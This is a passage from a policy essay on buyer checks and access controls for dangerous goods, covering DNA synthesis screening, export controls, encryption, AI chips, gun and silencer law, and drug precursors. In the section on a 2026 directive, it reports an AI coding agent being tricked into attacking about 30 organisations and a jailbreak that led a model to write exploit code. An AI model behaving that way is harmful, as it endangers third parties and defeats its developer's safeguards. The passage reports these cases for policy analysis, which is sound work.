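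*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports three experts' reactions, which the journal *Science* gathered. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but objected that it ignores sequences shorter than 50 bases and will create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening necessary but only one of many tools, since people can alter DNA without ordering it. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for pandemics.

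Some researchers go further and regard screening requirements as largely for show. They argue, according to a summary by Epstein and colleagues, that universities and funders already supervise the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. That supervision may work well for academic scientists, but it doesn't cover private buyers who belong to no institution.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, S. 3741, would require all companies that sell synthetic DNA in the United States to screen orders and verify customers who want dangerous sequences, whoever funds them. The House of Representatives has its own bill, H.R. 10197. In mid-November 2026, NTI was urging lawmakers to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

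The industry mostly supports a legal requirement, partly because companies that screen compete with companies that save money by not screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by leaders of DNA manufacturers and by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. But Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that large companies can also benefit from rules that are expensive for smaller rivals to follow. They suggest that a competitive market in outside screening services would help small suppliers.

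The European Commission proposed a broader requirement in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen orders, and those that failed to comply could face fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. National governments would audit suppliers according to risk. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

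Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. Under the British guidance, suppliers should verify every customer and update the details of regular customers every 18 months. China has no national screening policy, although major Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC.

American rules affect some of these foreign companies too. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. A Chinese or European supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will have to meet the American standard, and may then find it easier to screen its other orders the same way.

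### Benchtop synthesisers

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The manufacturer can check the buyer when it sells the machine, but after that no supplier receives the orders. A trustworthy buyer might also resell the machine or let someone else use it. When US officials consulted on their guidance in 2022, several respondents pointed out that manufacturers would have to keep track of each machine throughout its life.

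The check on each order then has to be built into the machine. The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to add software that screens a sequence before the machine makes it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Under the 2026 policy, machines that federally funded laboratories buy must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The screener in effect replaces the DNA company, and the owner needs its approval for each new sequence. The policy allows limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions.

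These rules apply only to new machines. Gronvall notes that laboratories already own many older synthesisers, which someone could still misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but does not require them to.

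## Control by destination and end use: exports

A computer-controlled milling machine can make car parts in one factory and quiet submarine propellers in another. Its manufacturer can usually sell it at home without government permission but may need a licence to export it. The government's decision depends on the destination country, the customer and the end use.

One reason governments check exports more strictly is that the danger depends on who has the goods. A government wants good propellers for its own navy but not for a hostile one. Punishment after the act also does little to deter a buyer abroad. An American court could convict Larry Wayne Harris, but it cannot imprison the director of a foreign shipyard, who may be following his own government's orders. This limit applies whether the possible harm is large or small. The exporter is within the court's reach, so the law makes the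 exporter a gatekeeper.

### From Cold War lists to end-use rules

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government issued its own licences, but an exception for a listed item generally needed every member's consent. The system relied on exporters to describe their goods honestly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers after telling Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model.

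Lists also miss goods that are too ordinary to include. In the 1980s Iraq bought machine tools, chemicals and electronics from Western companies for its nuclear, chemical and missile programmes. As these programmes came to light around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies adopted catch-all rules. These require a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for such weapons.

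The US Commerce Department can also require a particular company to get a licence for a particular kind of sale by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used these confidential letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

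Few exporters can tell which foreign companies work for a weapons programme, so in 1997 the department began publishing names on its Entity List. It has since added companies for other national security and foreign policy reasons, including the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019. A listed company may try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to many such affiliates, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the extension that November.

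For buyers who aren't on a list, BIS publishes know-your-customer guidance with examples of red flags, such as a small bakery ordering a powerful computer, or a customer offering cash for an expensive machine and turning down the usual installation and training. An exporter can normally rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag, in which case the exporter must resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or drop the sale. Telling sales staff not to ask questions is no defence, because the rules treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

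### One licence decision

Suppose an American company wants to sell a cloud company in Shanghai servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips, which are useful for training AI models.

The exporter first looks up the item. The H200 is strictly controlled because of its computing power, while an ordinary laptop is not. The exporter then considers the destination. Shipping H200s to China requires a licence, but selling them to a British-owned company in London normally would not. Guidance from BIS (2026) also requires a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, so the Shanghai company could not avoid the licence requirement by buying through a London branch.

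Officials next check whether the end user, the cloud company, is on the Entity List or has links to the Chinese military. They must also consider the end use, which is harder to assess because the company will rent the chips to others. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the buyer must screen its own customers to keep out prohibited users. The application must list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent laboratory must also confirm that the chips match their description in the application, which makes it harder to misdescribe the goods as Toshiba Machine did.

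Officials used to refuse such applications by default. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they now consider each case individually if the exporter meets these conditions and certifies that American buyers have enough supply. They may approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Once the servers are in Shanghai, the US government depends heavily on the cloud company to keep its promises.

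### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its strength depends partly on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed the same kind of licence as arms dealers. The official reasoning was that foreign adversaries would otherwise gain secure communications (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The government readily allowed exports with 40-bit keys, so the browser company Netscape made a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher broke the export version's encryption in eight days, using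 spare computing time at his institute.

Strong encryption was already spreading abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and people soon copied it to other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 PGP's publishers exported the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild it. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States.

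In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court on free-speech grounds. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He argued that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is speech, and that requiring a licence was therefore a prior restraint. A prior restraint requires official permission before publication, and the First Amendment rarely allows it.

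The trial judge agreed, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, with no firm deadline and no prompt review by a court. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. A court dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. The Supreme Court raised an objection to official discretion similar to the panel's when it rejected New York's gun permits in 2022.

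The new rules, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2000, allowed companies to sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Programmers could post publicly available source code online as long as they told the government where it was. Exports to a few embargoed countries remained banned.

Bernstein's lawsuit put pressure on the government, but he never won a final ruling, so the spread of copies and foreign products probably mattered at least as much. The controls depended on refused buyers struggling to find a substitute, but someone who could download equivalent software elsewhere had little need for a licence from an American exporter. American companies were also losing sales. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls during this period,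 lists encryption among several technologies for which strict controls drove buyers to foreign alternatives.

### From chips to remote computing

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than encryption software because very few companies can make them and nobody can copy one over the internet. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia then designed chips for Chinese customers that fell just below the limits, so officials extended the controls to those chips in October 2023. The law firm King & Spalding lists two more rounds of rules in late 2024.

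In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. According to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025), the rule required licences to supply advanced chips to countries other than 18 allies, with some exceptions, and set quotas on the computing power that most countries could import. It also brought model weights under export control for the first time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, this control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It did not cover open weights.

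On 13 May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying that it "stifled American innovation". In practice, BIS stopped enforcing the rule, and in May 2026 BIS still called this a "non-enforcement policy".

Chip controls had a gap because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in another country. A data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips, keep them there and let the Chinese company use them over the internet.

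BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters if the exporter reports the sale.

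This is an end-use control on a physical good. The government does not have to show that renting out a computer is an export, because the licence requirement applies to the chips. But much of the work falls to the data centre's operator, which has to know who its customers are and who ultimately owns them.

BIS (2026) stated in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

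### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department went further in June 2026, when it restricted access to two AI models that ran on their developer's servers. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

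Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, without details of the threat.

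Anthropic received an "is informed" letter at 5:21 p.m. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

Anthropic shut out Americans as well because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It could already block users by country, but the order depended on citizenship and residence status, so a French engineer in California could be a foreign person under it. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

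Access returned in stages:

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Selected partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | General public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

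In a second letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved the organisations and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

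Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, so honest users were still inconvenienced after access returned.

Anthropic could shut Fable down quickly because its users had never had a copy of the model. None of them could keep running it after Anthropic switched it off. In the encryption case, officials could not recall PGP after people had copied it.

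### The security case

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had already disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. American prosecutors could do little to deter the people behind such an attack, so refusing them access would be one of the few ways to stop them.

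Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* mentions another worry, that China might copy a model through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and had acted reluctantly after the company refused. An official told Axios that other companies' models were less dangerous than Mythos.

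Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that network defenders normally ask.

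If these tests are right, blocking this technique did little to reduce the danger, because an attacker could have used another model. But the tests covered only the technique that Amazon reported. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Officials had reason to worry about that, but they could have raised the same concern before the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected.

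### Process and legal authority

Many critics accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release but objected to how it had done so. Anthropic itself wanted officials to have this power under a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein (2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*) called the legal framework plausible but the letter "standardless", and urged Congress to set standards and a procedure. Only ten days before the letter, an executive order had set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing.

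Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his evidence and criteria in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They also asked whether he had followed the consultation process the law requires for controls on emerging technology, and whether other models had the same abilities.

The directive also raised suspicions because it singled out one company. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The digital-rights group EFF saw the directive as part of a pattern of arbitrary action against Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Without published criteria, outsiders had no good way to check whether officials were treating Anthropic like its competitors.

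Whether using a hosted model counts as an export was also in doubt. Export law covers the release of controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology. The Commerce Department could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay answers that, under export law, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the code.

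Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export. The House had also passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked it. The letter's worldwide scope was another weakness, because one of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries.

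Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the department's authority. It also made a version of Bernstein's free-speech argument, claiming that legal protections for "informational materials" cover the model and its answers.

### Dependence among allies

The directive cut off America's allies along with its adversaries. A European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2026) that measures against serious AI risks were justified but should not discriminate against trusted partners. At a G7 summit that week, French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the United States' recognition that the models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

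Woodward and Rogoyski compare this reaction to the history of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If the same happens with AI, a control that makes allies build or buy substitutes will become less effective each time the government uses it. Few countries can afford to train the most advanced models, though, so many of the substitutes may come from China.

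In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the idea that Washington was using a "kill switch" against Europe and thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern. The shutdown also affected Americans, and Fable was back worldwide within three weeks, which supports this view. But officials first restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when Fable returned.

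## Whether growing danger caused the shift

Danger is a better explanation of which goods governments control than of when the controls began. Within each regime, the strictest rules usually apply to the most harmful items, such as H200 chips rather than laptops, or strong sulphuric acid rather than weak. But the descriptive claim is that governments introduced checks because the danger had grown, and the timing gives much less support to this.

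"Growing danger" can mean that each misuse does more harm, that more people are able or willing to misuse something, or that the public is more afraid. The first two increase the harm that a check could prevent. Greater fear doesn't, although it may be what gets a law passed.

The table compares the four regimes, with pathogens and synthetic DNA in separate rows.

| Regime | What the state could already punish | When the check came | Event before it | Had the potential harm grown? | What made the check feasible |
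|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives precursors (EU) | Bombings and plots | 2013, tightened in 2019 | Bombings in Madrid (2004) and London (2005) | Not per bomb, though recipes had spread online | Weaker products that suited most customers |
| Guns (US) | Gun crime, and lying to a dealer | 1994, computerised in 1998 | Shooting of President Reagan (1981) | More murders than in earlier decades, but similar guns | Criminal records that officials could search quickly |
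| Pathogens (US) | Biological attacks, and possession for use as a weapon | 1997, widened in 2002 | Mail-order plague (1995), anthrax letters (2001) | No, the germs were the same | A small number of specialised laboratories |
| Synthetic DNA (US) | Making smallpox, and possessing dangerous pathogens without a peaceful reason | Industry protocol in 2009, federal funding rule in 2026 | Poliovirus made from ordered DNA (2002), a newspaper's smallpox order (2006) | Yes, more people could make a virus | Databases and software for comparing sequences |
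| Exports (US and allies) | Exporters who broke the rules on listed goods | About 1991 for unlisted goods | Discovery of Iraq's weapons programmes | Unclear | Exporters who already dealt with licensing officials |

Synthetic DNA best fits the explanation that growing danger caused the shift. After 2002, a skilled person could make poliovirus without a sample of it, though the virus was no deadlier than before. Guns partly fit, because the number of gun murders was at or near a record when Congress passed the Brady Act in 1993. The plague order revealed a danger that had existed for years and had not grown, though Congress may still have been right to act on what it had learned.

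### Shocking events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for incidents like the plague order. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, trace the term to John Kingdon, who argued in 1984 that statistics about a problem often don't get politicians' attention until a crisis or disaster highlights it. Thomas Birkland later defined focusing events more precisely as sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or group, or reveal a possible future harm to it, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. The plague order could qualify even though nobody was hurt.

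If shocks drive regulation, new checks should soon follow them even when the underlying danger is steady, and slow harms should lead to fewer new rules than sudden ones. COVID-19 offers some support. It had killed more than two million people by early 2021 and took up much of Congress's attention, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it had not yet produced robust lessons for similar hazards. They contrast it with the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to a major law in 1990.

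Gun laws allow a better test because there are many shootings and many state legislatures. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra count 940 deaths in public mass shootings in the United States from 1989 to 2014. Ordinary gun homicides killed 341,112 people, about 360 times as many. Yet state legislatures consider 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, according to Poliquin, and mass shootings influence lawmakers more than other homicides do. Lawmakers are therefore responding to something other than total harm.

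Poliquin and his co-authors found that mass shootings do not regularly lead states to tighten gun laws, and that Republican legislatures pass significantly more laws loosening them after a shooting. A shooting persuades some voters that guns are too easy to get and others that they need a gun for protection. It creates an opportunity to change the law, but those in power decide whether to tighten or loosen it.

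Two long delays also fit poorly with a theory of short political windows. The Brady Act came 12 years after the shooting that wounded James Brady, President Reagan's press secretary, and passed only once Bill Clinton, who supported it, was president. Congress also took 12 years after the Oklahoma City bombing to pass a law on ammonium nitrate, and the rules then stalled. Kingdon's full theory can allow for these delays, since it also requires a policy that is ready and a favourable political mood. Birkland adds that nobody can tell in advance which events will matter. These qualifications make the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a disaster that changes nothing doesn't count against it.

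### Cheaper checks and willing companies

A check can also become worthwhile because it gets cheaper, even if the product is no more dangerous than before. Under the break-even rule, a lower cost per buyer justifies a check at a lower level of harm. If this explanation is right, governments will forbid sales to certain people long before they check whether a buyer is one of them, and they will start checking when records improve.

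American gun law roughly followed that course. Congress banned sales to people with felony convictions 25 years before it passed the Brady Act. It set the timetable for the instant check in 1993, when murders were high. Gun murders had been falling for several years by the time the check began in 1998, but because the decision came earlier, this decline is weaker evidence than it seems against growing danger as the cause. Better records probably affected the design of the check more than Congress's decision to require one.

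Companies sometimes want checks too, either to stop careless competitors from undercutting them or because a single set of rules is easier to follow in several countries. If industry support were decisive, checks would become compulsory mainly where large suppliers already carried them out. DNA synthesis fits this pattern well, since the main manufacturers wrote their own screening protocol before the US government issued guidance. Guns and encryption don't fit it, since gun makers sued to stop the rule on home-assembly kits and software companies lost foreign customers because of the encryption controls.

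### A wider turn towards prevention

Checks on buyers may be part of a much larger change in how governments deal with crime. Steiker (1998), in *The Limits of the Preventive State*, describes a "preventive state" that tries to identify dangerous people and restrict their liberty before they commit crimes, through measures such as laws against loitering by gang members, detention before trial, and registers of sex offenders. Steiker traces this state to the nineteenth century, when governments created modern police forces and built prisons and mental hospitals. She argues that courts had examined the limits of prevention much less than those of punishment.

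On this account, preventive rules should spread through many areas of law at about the same time, including areas where no single offence could kill many people. Loitering is one example. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law review article, describes another, in which American regulators have made large companies police other businesses over the past two decades. Regulators have required Facebook to monitor how app developers handle private data, and sued Amazon over purchases that children made inside games. These harms are real but far from catastrophic. According to the article, this approach helps regulators who are short of resources, which is a reason to use gatekeepers whatever the level of danger.

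The timing of these controls only loosely fits a general turn towards prevention. The Brady Act and the first pathogen rules came in the 1990s, when Steiker described preventive policies as "all the rage". But Congress had required owners to register machine guns in 1934, and the Western allies had controlled exports to the Soviet bloc since 1949. The United States also relaxed its encryption controls in 2000, during the supposed turn. And most of Steiker's examples restrain people whom officials already suspect or have convicted, while a check at a shop applies to every buyer.

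This account also does not exclude growing danger as a cause. Lucia Zedner and Andrew Ashworth, criminal law scholars at Oxford, argued in a 2019 article that both threats to security and demands for public protection had pushed states towards prevention. Prevent Watch, which supports people affected by Britain's Prevent counter-terrorism programme, quotes this argument in a summary of the article. The argument leaves open how much the threats and the demands each contributed.

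### Dangerous goods without checks, and milder goods with them

In July 2016 a man drove a hired lorry into a crowd in Nice, France, and killed 86 people. A homemade bomb killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester the next year. Private customers in Europe cannot buy strong hydrogen peroxide, which can be used to make explosives, without a special licence. A lorry hire company will ask for a driving licence, but that shows only that the customer can drive.

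Governments have good reasons to treat lorries differently from concentrated peroxide. Lorries are far more useful to the public, and a hire company has almost no way to recognise an attacker. Lorries fit the premise about inadequate punishment but fit the other three premises poorly. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that danger alone leads to checks, but not against the normative argument.

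Politics explains some other gaps, such as the omission of pistols from the National Firearms Act. Criminals used pistols more than any other gun, so a law based on danger would have covered them.

Access controls also apply to milder dangers, as when shops in many countries ask young customers for proof of age before selling them beer. One bottle does little harm, but millions of teenagers might otherwise buy alcohol, and the check takes only a few seconds. For similar reasons, the United States limits sales of cold medicines that people can turn into methamphetamine. In both cases, the number of potential misusers matters more than the harm from each misuse, so a theory about catastrophic danger would not explain either restriction.

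### Silencers

Recent changes to American rules on silencers, which make gunshots quieter, show that governments can loosen a control without finding that the danger has fallen. In 1934, Congress set a $200 tax on silencers to discourage sales, and it never raised the amount. The Smoking Gun's *Congress Cuts Taxes on Silencers and Short Barreled Firearms*, from the gun-control group Everytown, puts the original tax at more than $4,700 in today's money. Inflation had therefore cut the tax's real value by about 96 percent before Congress abolished it.

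In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to remove silencers and short-barrelled guns from the act. According to MeatEater's *Congress Just Took the First Step Towards Suppressor Deregulation*, the Senate parliamentarian found that this broke the rules on what a budget bill may contain but allowed the tax cut, so registration survived for the time being. When the tax fell to zero on 1 January 2026, the government received 150,000 applications in a day, up from a daily average of 2,500 in 2025, according to an industry figure that Park cites in *No More $200 Tax Stamp on Suppressors in 2026*. Many of those buyers had probably been waiting for the tax to end.

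The tax cut then led James Wesley Hendrix, a federal judge in Texas, to strike down the registration requirement as well. The requirement had rested for nearly 90 years on Congress's power to tax, and Hendrix held that a tax of zero could no longer support it, as Diaz (2026) explains in *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*. The order protected only the parties to the case. It took effect on 13 August after the Justice Department let a seven-day appeal deadline pass, as White (2026) reported in *Texas court order kicks in striking federal rules on silencers*.

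On 9 October the Justice Department stopped enforcing registration for silencers and short-barrelled guns across most of the country. In *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (Richer, 2026), the head of ATF says a nationwide policy was the fairest way to avoid a confusing patchwork of rules. A preference for uniform rules can thus weaken controls as well as strengthen them.

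People who buy silencers from dealers must still pass the ordinary background check, and about 15 states still require federal registration. But Lickenbrock (2026) points out in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA "Liberty and Justice For All"* that private sellers in some states can now sell a silencer without any check. Registration still applies to machine guns, so danger continues to influence which weapons the government controls most strictly.

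Supporters of the change based their case mainly on law and inconvenience. In *Letter to DOJ re OB3 Court Ruling* (2026), from Senator Daines's office, members of Congress relied on the limits of the taxing power to urge the Justice Department not to appeal. Gun-rights groups had long complained about the forms, fingerprints and waiting. Under the break-even rule, a government could reasonably drop a check if it had underestimated the burden on honest buyers, even if silencers were as dangerous as before.

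Opponents did talk about danger. The *Letter to AG Blanche Regarding Defense of National Firearms Act* (2026), from Senator Padilla's office, credits registration with a "critical role" in reducing crimes committed with these weapons. If so, a low crime rate under the old rules is weak evidence of how dangerous silencers would be without those rules. Crime figures from before and after October 2026 may help settle the question.

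### New checks brought new crimes

In all four regimes, governments added access controls but kept the existing penalties, and then created or widened offences for people who evaded the checks. Examples include the American offence of straw purchasing and the European ban on keeping restricted chemicals without a licence. The claim that regulation moves from punishing users to controlling access is therefore misleading.

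The same thing has happened well beyond dangerous goods. Duff, in *A Criminal Law for Citizens*, notes that many of the 1,750 offences Britain had created since 1997 appear in laws that are not mainly about crime, but that set out requirements and make it an offence not to meet them. Duff also describes a growing number of offences that cover conduct some way removed from the main crime. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, for example, makes it a crime to withhold certain information from the police, or to possess an article in circumstances that reasonably suggest a terrorist purpose.

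Without the risk of punishment that these offences create, buyers would have little reason to tell the truth in the check. Their deterrent effect may still be small, as it is for denied gun buyers in the United States, whom federal prosecutors hardly ever charge.

They also raise a question of fairness. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* objects to punishing people for intentions they have not acted on, or for conduct so far removed from a crime that punishment isn't justified. The objection to punishment is weak when someone lies to a gun dealer, since the lie is already a completed wrong. It is stronger when the offence is possession alone, because a hobbyist who keeps an old bottle of strong acid in the shed may break the same law as someone preparing a bomb.

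## Whether access controls reduce harm

Catastrophic misuse is too rare for anyone to measure directly whether checks on buyers prevent it. Suppose a country would suffer one major attack every ten years on average, and a new check halves the risk. The chance of 20 years without an attack would be 37 percent with the check and 14 percent without it, so 20 such years would be weak evidence that the check works.

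Researchers have therefore studied harms that happen often enough to be counted, mainly those from illegal drugs and guns. Government investigators have also tested some checks by trying to get past them.

### Two ways to estimate an effect

In a before-and-after comparison, researchers track a measure such as monthly hospital admissions for several years and check whether it departs from its earlier trend when a law takes effect. Something else may have changed at the same time, which researchers can partly guard against by also checking outcomes the law shouldn't affect. If methamphetamine arrests fall after a law limits the drug's ingredients but cocaine and heroin arrests don't change, a general change in policing is a less likely explanation.

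A synthetic control adds a comparison with places that didn't change their law. To study a gun law in Connecticut, researchers look for a weighted mix of other states whose combined gun homicide rate closely followed Connecticut's before the law. The estimated effect is the gap between the two rates after the law. Researchers repeat the calculation for states that didn't pass the law, and if many of those show a gap just as large, the result for Connecticut may be due to chance. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022) explain in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* that the method needs a close match over a long period and no other changes in gun law during the study.

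### Methamphetamine ingredients

The best evidence on precursor controls comes from methamphetamine, a stimulant that producers can make from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, both ingredients of ordinary medicines. Making these two chemicals takes a large industrial plant, so relatively few companies do it, and their small number should make the supply easier to control.

The United States restricted these chemicals in stages from 1989. Cunningham and Liu (2003) compared hospital admissions related to methamphetamine before and after each federal rule. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, give their results:

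| Year of rule | California | Arizona | Nevada | How long the fall lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | −35% | No figure | No figure | Up to three years |
| 1995 | −48% | −71% | −52% | Admissions began to rise again after six months |
| 1996 | No effect | No effect | No effect | – |
| 1997 | −53% | −25% | −77% | Admissions began to rise again after a year |

The 1996 rule may have failed because it covered products that large producers seldom used.

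The disruption of the methamphetamine market in 1995 may have been the largest disruption of a drug market in any rich country for decades. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity dropped from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, drug treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55 percent. But they found no substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18 months.

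The two studies appear to describe the same fall. Cunningham and Liu linked it to the new federal rule, while Dobkin and Nicosia linked it to the closure of a company that had been diverting chemicals to drug producers. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effects of two events so close together. The studies are therefore good evidence that cutting off the ingredients reduced harm for a time, but weaker evidence that a rule on sales would have done so without the closure.

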